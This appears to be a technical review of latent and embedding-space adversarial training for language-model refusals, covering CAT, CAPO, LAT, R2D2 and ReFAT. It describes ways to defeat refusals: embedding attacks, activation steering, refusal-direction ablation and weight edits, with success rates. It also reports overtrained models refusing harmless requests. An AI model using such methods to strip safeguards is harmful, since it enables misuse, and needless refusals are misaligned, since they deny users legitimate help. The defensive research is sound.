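# Latent and embedding-space adversarial training of language models: does its robustness hold against stronger latent attacks?

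## Attacks and training inside a language model

Latent adversarial training and embedding-space adversarial training are closely related ways of making a language model harder to misuse. Companies that release chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, pieces of text that get a harmful answer anyway. In both methods, an algorithm alters the vectors that the model computes with, rather than the text, to push it towards a harmful answer during training, and the developer trains the model to refuse despite these changes. Embedding-space training alters the vectors that enter the model, while latent training alters vectors that the model later computes from them.

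If the training works, the model refuses under the kind of alteration used in training. An attacker has no reason to use only that kind, so experiments are needed to test whether the refusals survive alterations that are larger, of a different kind, or made elsewhere in the model. Understanding the results requires some idea of what happens between a request and a refusal.

### From request to refusal

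In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, the request "Write a program that can hack into a secure network". The model declined in one sentence. Before the model processed the request, a program called the tokenizer split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token's embedding is its row of numbers in a table called the embedding matrix.

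From here on the model works only with vectors. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, summarise the process in a few formulas. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at that position when it enters layer $l$. At the first layer this vector is just the embedding, $h_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$. Each layer then adds to it twice:

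$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the same and earlier positions. The MLP step is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

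The running vector $h$ is the residual stream, and its values at the inner layers are activations, or latents. Each layer only adds to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A vector that someone adds at layer 10 is therefore still present at layer 20 unless the layers between have learned to remove it. A change at one position can also affect later positions through attention, but never earlier ones.

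To find how refusal is represented inside a model, Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations of each group at every layer, at the positions just after the instruction. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a candidate vector for each layer and position. They kept the candidate $r$ that did best on a validation set, where adding it had to cause refusals, removing it had to prevent them, and the model's behaviour otherwise had to change little.

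This vector is called the refusal direction. In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing it (ablation) made the models refuse less often and led them to give harmful answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Refusal probably depends on more than this one direction, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions, pointing different ways, for 11 categories of refusal. It also reports that some components of refusal remained after ablation.

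### Where an attacker can intervene

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine and overwrite any of these vectors while it runs. Such attacks are called continuous because the attacker can set the vectors to any real numbers, whereas a discrete attack consists of actual text.

The embeddings are the easiest place to start. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, appended a few freely chosen vectors, with no limit on their size, to each harmful request. They adjusted the vectors until the model was likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is a guide". The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response judged harmful, was 100% on every model they tested, including two protected by circuit breaking, another defence against jailbreaks. Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues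 (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, broke six open-weight models by adding random noise to the embeddings and trying repeatedly, so even a gradient search may be unnecessary. An attacker can also work deeper in the model, by adding a vector to the activations at some layer or ablating the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as that ablation, so the attacker needs to do it only once.

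ASR depends on how an attack is tested. On Llama-2 7B, Arditi and colleagues' weight edit had an ASR of 22.6% with the default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and 79.9% without it. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out. ASR also depends on the number of tries. Schwinn and colleagues checked the model's output 20 times during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any of the 20 outputs was harmful. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the judge, the requests and the number of attempts match.

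Someone who types into a hosted chat service can't do any of this directly. The tokenizer converts their text into tokens, and each token has exactly one embedding, so they can only choose from a finite list of embeddings. The interface imposes this restriction, since the model itself will process any vectors of the right shape. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running language models on a server, explains in *Prompt Embedding Inputs* how an operator can let users submit embeddings instead of text. It advises doing this only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the program.

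Text changes a model's activations only indirectly. Mishra and colleagues proved that adding a steering vector, a vector added to the activations to change behaviour, almost surely puts the model in a state that no prompt can produce. Each prompt gives a single point in the space of activations, and the prompts are countable, so they leave most of the space empty. The proof covers vectors made by subtracting averages, such as the refusal direction.

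But the theorem is about exact equality, which an attacker does not need. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt comes close to a steered state. In one of their own experiments, prompts with 32 or 64 worked examples of compliance overcame the model's refusals, as steering does, even though its activations moved further away from the steered ones. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) instead derives conditions under which a vector added at one position does give exactly the same output as an extra token in the prompt. The derivation covers one attention head in one layer, with everything else held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not extend it to a whole model.

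Attempts to turn continuous attacks into text have had mixed results. When Schwinn and colleagues replaced each of their optimised vectors with the nearest real embedding, the attack stopped working. They also used an embedding attack to get a Llama 2 model to write jailbreaks. With 200 attempts at each request, these texts reached an ASR of 43.6%. Without the embedding attack, Llama 2 generally declined to write any.

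### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

The training methods come from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted classifiers that give the right label even when someone has changed the picture slightly in the most damaging way. They wrote this down as a minimax problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

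Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner problem is a search for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss the most. The outer problem is ordinary training on the perturbed input. Training alternates between the two, searching for a new perturbation after each update to the model.

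The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of $\delta$, measured by a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has an $\ell_2$ norm of 5 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4. The perturbed inputs allowed by the budget form a ball around the original input.

For the inner search Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and takes a small step. If the step has left the ball, the algorithm moves $\delta$ back to the nearest point inside. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, it would shrink $(3, 4)$ to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then it repeats:

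$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for the move back into the ball. Taking the sign of the gradient suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which was theirs.

For a language model, $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ a refusal. Searching for adversarial text to add to the request at every training step takes too much compute, because the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches within a small ball around each token's embedding. The paper used the $\ell_2$ norm, ten search steps, and budgets of 0.05 to 0.1 relative to the average magnitude of the model's token embeddings. The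 search is targeted, meaning that it looks for the perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, rather than one that only makes a refusal unlikely.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) splits the model at some layer, so that $f$ maps the input to activations and $g$ maps activations to the output. The inner search then maximises $L(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y)$ instead of $L(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y)$. This version was untargeted, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) introduced a targeted one.

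Mądry and colleagues concluded from the minimax formula that if the loss is small for every allowed perturbation, none of them can fool the model. This guarantee covers only perturbations inside the allowed ball, and it holds only if the inner search finds the worst one.

### Stronger than in training

An attack can exceed what the model met in training along five axes: budget, layer, position, search and kind.

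The simplest way to strengthen an attack is to give it a larger budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits under perturbations of up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$ per pixel. Its accuracy held up to that value and fell sharply just beyond it. With images, some failure is inevitable at a large enough budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole picture a uniform grey. There is less reason to limit the budget when attacking language models, because the attacker can leave the request intact. Schwinn and colleagues put vectors of unlimited size after the request and still got fluent text.

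The layer where a perturbation is added matters because only the layers after that point process it. If a developer trains with perturbations at layer 8, the model may learn to correct them anywhere from there on. An attacker who adds a perturbation at layer 20 bypasses any correction that happens earlier.

Attacks also differ in the token positions they use. Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the tokens of the request, Schwinn and colleagues added new positions after it, and Arditi and colleagues intervened at all positions, including those in the answer. Covering more positions does not always add much effect. Across four models and five tasks, Zhu and Zhu found that steering only at the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the answer.

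A better search covers the same ball more thoroughly, for example by using more steps and starting points. Against the digit network, PGD with 40 steps from one starting point reduced accuracy to 93.2%, while 100 steps and 20 starting points reduced it to 89.3%. The difference can be far larger when the first search was poor. The developers of circuit breaking had reported that even latent attacks had little success against it, but Schwinn and colleagues broke it completely with an embedding attack of 2,000 steps, ten times their usual number. A successful attack of this kind is the most damaging to a defence because it shows that the training fell short of its stated aim, whereas attacks with a larger budget or at another layer fall outside that aim.

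Finally, the attacker can make a different kind of change. Ablating the refusal direction replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h,$$

where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. This deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along $\hat r$. The size of the change is $|\hat r^{\top} h|$, which depends on the activation, and no $\varepsilon$ limits it. Ablation as Arditi and colleagues practise it also acts at every layer and every position. If a model trained on bounded perturbations at one layer fails under it, the failure alone does not reveal which of these differences was responsible.

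### Open weights and unseen prompts

Attacks that most users cannot carry out matter for two reasons, which *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats as two threat models, each with its own question.

One case is the open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. A closed model may end up in the same position if its weights are stolen. Here the continuous attack is itself the threat, so the defense should be judged by how well the model resists it.

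The other case is a model behind a text interface, where the worry is a prompt that nobody has found yet. Testers cannot try every prompt, since there are more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, where builders test a structure under heavier loads than it will carry. A model that withstands attackers who can change its activations may well withstand those who can only write prompts. Casper and colleagues consider only this second case and explicitly exclude attackers with access to the latents. They count it as an advantage that latent perturbations can produce activations that no known input produces.

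The same test result can mean different things for published weights and for a hosted service. Mishra and colleagues tested two attacks on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone LAT. Forcing the answer to begin with "Here" worked on none of the harmful requests, compared with 92.8% against the ordinary version. Steering the LAT version's activations worked on 91%. The 91% is the relevant figure for anyone deciding whether to publish the weights. For a hosted service, the zero is encouraging, but it comes from one simple attack. How much the 91% should worry the operator depends on how closely the success of activation attacks tracks the success of prompt attacks, which the theorem about unreachable states cannot settle.

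## Training against perturbations found by gradient search

Casper and colleagues developed LAT for failures that a developer has not foreseen. They therefore trained only on examples of good behaviour and searched for any perturbation that made the good output unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues wanted to prevent jailbreaks specifically, so they could search for perturbations that steered the model towards a given harmful answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues did the same for LAT in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The methods share the minimax form, but they need different data and expose the model to different perturbations.

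### Untargeted latent adversarial training

Untargeted LAT maximises the loss $L(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y)$ over the perturbation and minimises it over the weights, where $y$ is a good output and $f$ and $g$ are again the layers before and after the perturbation. To give Llama-2-7B-chat something to unlearn, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight backdoors, keywords that trigger a nonsensical response. They then trained it with perturbations on 10,000 desirable examples.

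Each step of this second stage begins by running the input through the first four layers as usual. PGD then searches for a $\delta$ that, when added to the resulting activations, makes the rest of the model assign a low probability to the desirable text. With $\delta$ still added, the optimiser updates the weights to raise that probability. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the unperturbed batch. This keeps the search out of irrelevant parts of the activation space, but it also narrows the set of perturbations the model is trained on.

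Casper and colleagues chose layer 4 of 32 by trying different layers. They limited the perturbation to an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which treats every entry of an activation vector alike, although some entries may vary much more than others. They tried rescaling the entries first and saw no clear difference. After training with several values of $\varepsilon$, they concluded that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to set in a principled way.

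An untargeted search also has a weakness when used to train refusals, because it can make a refusal unlikely by making the model produce gibberish rather than comply. If that happens, the model gets little training in refusing when a perturbation pushes it to comply. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and left targeted attacks to future work. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The untargeted version did much worse against two of six prompt attacks and about as well or slightly worse against most of the others, but it reduced the model's general abilities less.

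### The losses of R2D2

The targeted methods borrow their loss functions from R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains on adversarial text. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced R2D2 in *HarmBench* (2024), together with a set of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences.

R2D2 uses the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack, which appends a string of tokens to a request and improves the string one token swap at a time. In each round, it uses gradients to propose swaps, runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best. Finding one string for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. Starting from scratch at every training step would be too slow, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 adversarial requests throughout training. At each step, they drew eight, improved each with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then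 updated the weights. Every 50 steps, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied.

For an adversarial request $\hat x$ that aims at a harmful answer $t$, the update lowers the sum

$$-\log P(\text{refusal}\mid\hat x)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(t\mid\hat x)\big)$$

plus an ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. The first term is the "toward" loss, which rewards the refusal. The second is the "away" loss, which penalises the harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on both, which is why the third term is there.

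The R2D2 model still refused many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data, and the model answered only 42.5% of them. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely.

### Continuous adversarial training

CAT uses the same three kinds of loss but searches over embeddings instead of text. Each harmful training example consists of a request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". A batch holds 64 examples, with seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

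A training step starts with the search. While the weights stay fixed, the algorithm takes ten PGD steps for each harmful request to raise $\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$, the log-probability of the harmful answer. Here $x+\delta$ stands for the request's embeddings with a separate vector $\delta_i$ added to each. The budget applies to every $\delta_i$ on its own, so a longer request leaves more room for change in total. The optimiser then updates the weights to lower

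$$\underbrace{-\tfrac12\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\tfrac12\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;-\;\underbrace{\log P_\theta(y'\mid x')}_{\text{utility}},$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ come from an ordinary conversation, without any perturbation.

CAT's away term, unlike R2D2's, has no lower limit. If $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer, R2D2's term is $-\log(1-p)$, which levels off at zero as $p$ shrinks. CAT's term before weighting is $\log p$, which is $-4.6$ at a probability of 1% and $-9.2$ at 0.01%. The optimiser can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely, at the expense of everything else. In preliminary experiments, models whose training went too far in this direction stopped answering ordinary requests.

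Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's version and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. They kept $\log p$ and added cut-offs beyond which further improvement barely lowers the loss. For most models, the away term's cut-off is $-5$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%. The toward term's cut-off is 0.5, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 61%.

Because the budget is relative to the average embedding size, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 lets the search move each embedding by up to a tenth of that average. The main text gives 0.1 for two small models, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3, 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. However, the appendix lists 0.3 for the CAT versions of Gemma and Phi-3. This discrepancy affects how to interpret later tests on these two models, because a perturbation of size 0.2 would be twice the training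 budget given in the main text but well within the one given in the appendix.

To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to its layers. They also tried replacing the ten search steps with a single step whose length equals the radius of the ball. In a test on Gemma with CAPO, CAT's preference-based variant, the single step gave a similar gain in robustness against GCG and slightly worse results on general benchmarks.

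### The preference-based variant

Continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO) uses the same search but needs no ordinary conversations. It builds on a family of methods that train a model to prefer one answer to another, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, define

$$h=\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{P_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

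This number shows how much the refusal has gained on the harmful answer since training began. CAPO minimises the average of

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,$$

a loss from an existing method called identity preference optimisation. (The paper prints a minus sign in front, which would suit the logarithmic loss of a related method but would here drive $h$ away from its target.)

With $\beta=0.25$, the setting for Gemma, the target is $h=2$. At this target, the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer, with the perturbation in place, are $e^2\approx7.4$ times what they were in the original model without one. A larger gain raises the loss again, so the loss does not reward pushing the harmful answer's probability towards zero, and CAPO runs without the cut-offs that CAT needs.

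Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this loss also keeps the model close to the original, which prevents it from refusing everything. The frozen copy always processes the clean request, because training became unstable when they perturbed its input too.

But the training set contains only harmful requests, so the loss doesn't directly measure how the model treats ordinary ones. Leaving out the utility data evidently works for some models and not for others. Phi-3 answered 90% of the 40 harmless requests after CAPO, compared with 65% after CAT, but Mistral-7B answered only 64% after CAPO, compared with 100% after CAT.

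Most later changes to CAT keep the same embedding search. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which replaces the plain average over harmful examples with one that favours those with a high loss. Each example's weight is proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and the temperature is 1, the second gets 88% of the weight. WARDEN either learns the temperature along with the model or sets it by solving a small optimisation problem at each training step.

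Zhang and colleagues kept each original method's attack and budget, and they warn that reweighting known examples does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. They also applied WARDEN to Dékány and colleagues' MixAT, which combines embedding perturbations with changes to the text and uses about as much compute as CAT.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) instead add a fourth term to the loss, which penalises an embedding matrix that stretches some directions much more than others. They too keep CAT's search, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ on all six models.

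### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues started from refusal training (RT), which uses the toward and away losses without an adversary. They had Mistral-7B write harmful requests, Zephyr-7B answer them and Llama-2-7B-chat refuse them. The model therefore learns from refusals written for each request, whereas CAT uses the same refusal sentence for every request.

Call the refusal $c$ and the harmful answer $r$. Leaving the layers out of the notation, the search minimises

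$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big),$$

and the weight update minimises

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P(c\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(r\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

The attack and defence losses are the same formula with the labels flipped. Unlike an untargeted search, this one gains little by making the model produce gibberish, because the first term of $L_{\text{attack}}$ stays high until the harmful answer becomes likely. The defence loss uses the $\log(1-p)$ form of the away term, which Xhonneux and colleagues could not get to work. The two groups used different data and models, so their results don't show which form is better in general.

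The perturbations enter the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32, each with its own $\ell_2$ budget, and PGD optimises all four together. The perturbation at layer 8 changes the activations that reach layer 16, where another is added, so their combined effect can exceed what any one budget would allow. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and after some experiments they adopted four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. They chose the budgets by trying a range of values.

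The training perturbs only the prompt's token positions. The search computes its loss on the harmful answer, while the weight update computes its loss on the refusal. Both texts follow the same prompt, but a perturbation fitted to the fifth token of the harmful answer would have no meaningful counterpart in the refusal.

In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding-space training in the style of Xhonneux and colleagues. The resulting method, RT-EAT-LAT, also trains the layers before the eighth to handle perturbations. With latent perturbations alone, those layers would never process a perturbed vector during training.

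To preserve the model's abilities, each update also includes a loss on harmless requests with no adversary present. For Llama 2 this was ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat. For Llama 3 it was a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$L_{\text{benign}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big].$$

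Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset, even if its own would have been better. The KL penalty pulls it towards the outputs it would have given before training, so the quality of the dataset's answers matters less. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results with the penalty.

They also used targeted LAT to remove backdoors and to make models forget chosen knowledge. In the forgetting experiments, both the size and the shape of the perturbation budget affected the results. When they attacked a slightly earlier layer than usual, they had to shrink the ball that limited the perturbations, because otherwise the model didn't learn to forget at all. When they stretched the ball to match the directions in which activations naturally vary, the model forgot less but kept more of its general ability.

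Later papers that use LAT differ in their settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports a budget of 6.0, applied at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. The search takes 16 steps, and each round includes four updates to the weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which aims to stop a model from leaking private information, uses a budget of 2.0 at four layers and eight search steps. The budgets are hard to compare because activations differ in size between models and between layers of the same model, so the same budget may allow a drastic change in one place and a slight one in another.

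It is equally unclear which layer is best to attack. Casper and colleagues preferred an early one. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) tests a related method on Qwen3-8B by attacking one layer at a time. Attacking layers 8 to 16 reduced ASR the most, while attacking the embeddings or the final layers helped much less. Raising the budget above 1 brought diminishing returns. The method works through personality traits instead of refusals, so the best layers for LAT may differ.

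### Cost compared with R2D2

Continuous perturbations are much cheaper to find than adversarial text. The network gives exact gradients for a vector, so one forward pass (running the model) and one backward pass (computing gradients) are enough to improve every entry at once. GCG has to try out hundreds of candidate tokens for each swap. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the costs as follows, counting forward and backward passes together:

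| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Training steps | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Passes for the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per step on one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

CAPO needs more passes than CAT despite taking fewer steps, because all 64 examples in each batch are harmful requests that need a search. The paper's headline figure, that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes, is based on CAPO's total. The ratio for CAT would be about 708.

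Both ratios are probably too high. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. Using 500 steps reduces the ratios to about 75 for CAPO and 177 for CAT. Mazeika and colleagues also report eight adversarial examples per step, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues counted 32 from the published code. Using eight as well would reduce the ratios to about 19 and 45.

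GPU time is a more practical measure. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. At 3.2 seconds per step, CAT would finish in about 42 minutes on one A100. The timings are rough, as the table gives CAT and CAPO the same time per step even though CAPO runs eight times as many searches. But Fu and Wang measured complete CAT runs that took from 5.6 minutes for a 2-billion-parameter model to 16.5 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter one, so CAT does train quickly.

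Sheshadri and colleagues found a smaller gap in compute. By their count, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training and RT-EAT-LAT needed nine times as many, so R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many as RT-EAT-LAT. But R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Much of the difference is probably because a GPU can process many of GCG's candidates in parallel, which the count of passes doesn't reflect.

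Adding the latent perturbations required no more passes than embedding-space training alone. The backward pass already goes through every layer to reach the embeddings, so it can also compute the gradients at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a variant that takes even less compute. It freezes the model, trains a small module at a single layer and uses a surrogate model to help with the search.

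### What the training does not cover

Latent and embedding-space adversarial training use less compute because they replace adversarial text with a different set of perturbations, and each method covers only part of what an attacker could do.

R2D2's suffixes consist of real tokens, and no $\varepsilon$ limits how far their embeddings lie from those they replace. The continuous methods, by contrast, train only on perturbations inside the $\varepsilon$-ball. Casper and colleagues also clip activations to their usual range, so even a small perturbation is cut back if it pushes an activation outside that range.

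CAT and CAPO perturb only the embeddings. Those perturbations also affect deeper layers, but only in ways that the earlier layers can produce. Untargeted LAT perturbs a single early layer. RT-EAT-LAT covers the most depth, but only two of Llama 2's 32 layers come after its last perturbation, so an attack at layer 31 bypasses almost all of the trained network. An attack at layer 12 is a milder case because that layer lies between two trained layers, and the model may already have learned to correct similar changes there.

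CAT, CAPO and targeted LAT all leave the answer unperturbed during the search. An attacker who runs the model, however, can process the prompt normally and then change the activations at every token the model writes. CAT and CAPO also do not train against free vectors appended to the request, which Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack uses. The LAT baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* has even narrower coverage, perturbing only the last 20 tokens at one layer to match attacks that add a suffix.

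The search runs for only ten steps, so it may not find the worst perturbation in the ball. The targeted methods also search for only one harmful answer to each request, and another perturbation of the same size might produce a different harmful answer that the search did not target. Untargeted LAT does not have this restriction, but its search may produce perturbations that only make the text incoherent.

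Every continuous method here adds a bounded vector that PGD has fitted to one example, whereas ablating the refusal direction applies one rule to all requests. The search in targeted LAT could find the same change at one of its four layers if that change fits within the perturbation budget. It could not reproduce the ablation at all layers and in the answer, so a developer who wants the model to withstand that attack has to explicitly train against it.

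## Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, train a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed. Their method, ReFAT, computes the perturbation from a formula, so it needs no gradient search. They expect it to protect against other attacks too, arguing that successful prompt attacks push the activations against the refusal direction and that removing the direction is close to the worst perturbation an attacker could choose. The evidence for the first claim is considerably stronger than for the second.

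### Removing a direction from an activation

Written as a formula, the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues compute for layer $l$ and position $i$ is

$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h_i^{(l)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h_i^{(l)}(x).$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged $(6,5)$ on harmful requests and $(2,2)$ on harmless ones. Then $r=(4,3)$, which has length 5, and $\hat r=(0.8,0.6)$. If a new harmful request has the activation $h=(5,5)$, its value along the refusal direction is $\hat r^\top h=4+3=7$. Ablation subtracts $7\hat r=(5.6,4.2)$ and leaves $(-0.6,0.8)$, which has a value of 0 along that direction.

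Zero is not necessarily a typical value for a harmless request. In the example, the harmless average has the value 2.8. Yu and colleagues found that harmless requests were not centred near zero in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and in small early experiments the model's performance fell when they simply zeroed the direction. When they attack a model, they therefore remove the component and put back a constant:

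$$h'=h-\hat r\hat r^\top h+c\,\hat r.$$

Different choices of $c$ give different interventions, and subtracting the whole vector $r$ gives yet another:

| Intervention | Result for $h=(5,5)$ | Value along $\hat r$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(5,\,5)$ | 7 |
| Ablation ($c=0$) | $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0 |
| Reset to the harmless average ($c=2.8$) | $(1.64,\,2.48)$ | 2.8 |
| Reset to the harmful average ($c=7.8$) | $(5.64,\,5.48)$ | 7.8 |
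| Subtracting $r$ | $(1,\,2)$ | 2 |

Yu and colleagues compute a separate refusal direction for each layer, always from the last token of the user's turn.

### What prompt attacks do to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested a single adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction under the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless instructions. It also shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction from the instruction to the suffix.

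Yu and colleagues extended this to four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: GCG, two automated methods that rewrite the request (PAIR and AutoDAN), and jailbreaks written by people. Starting from 400 harmful requests, they kept the attacked versions that got a harmful answer and averaged the shift in activations that each attack caused. In all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed against the refusal direction much more than chance would predict.

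But this result is less surprising given that it covers only the prompts on which the attack succeeded. The model refused none of them, so the projection of its activations onto a direction that tracks refusal should be low, however the attack worked.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran a causal test. They gave the models the successful prompts again, but reset the value along the refusal direction to its average for the original harmful requests. This effectively disabled all four attacks.

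Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it in this test might block an attack that worked by some other means. Yu and colleagues' checks on general ability partly address this concern. With the value held at its level for harmful requests, Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, which would be impossible if the model were refusing everything. Counting refusals of harmless requests under the same intervention would address the concern more directly.

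*Centered Ablation* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of a jailbreak's effect lies along the refusal direction. It compares activations on harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates, which are fixed texts wrapped around a request. The average shift had a cosine with the refusal direction of −0.72 on a Qwen model, −0.30 on a Llama model and −0.82 on a Gemma model. Squaring these cosines gives the share of the shift's squared length along that direction, which is 52%, 9% and 67% respectively. The shifts from eight templates differed considerably, with an average cosine of about 0.3 between them, but all of them lowered the value along the refusal direction.

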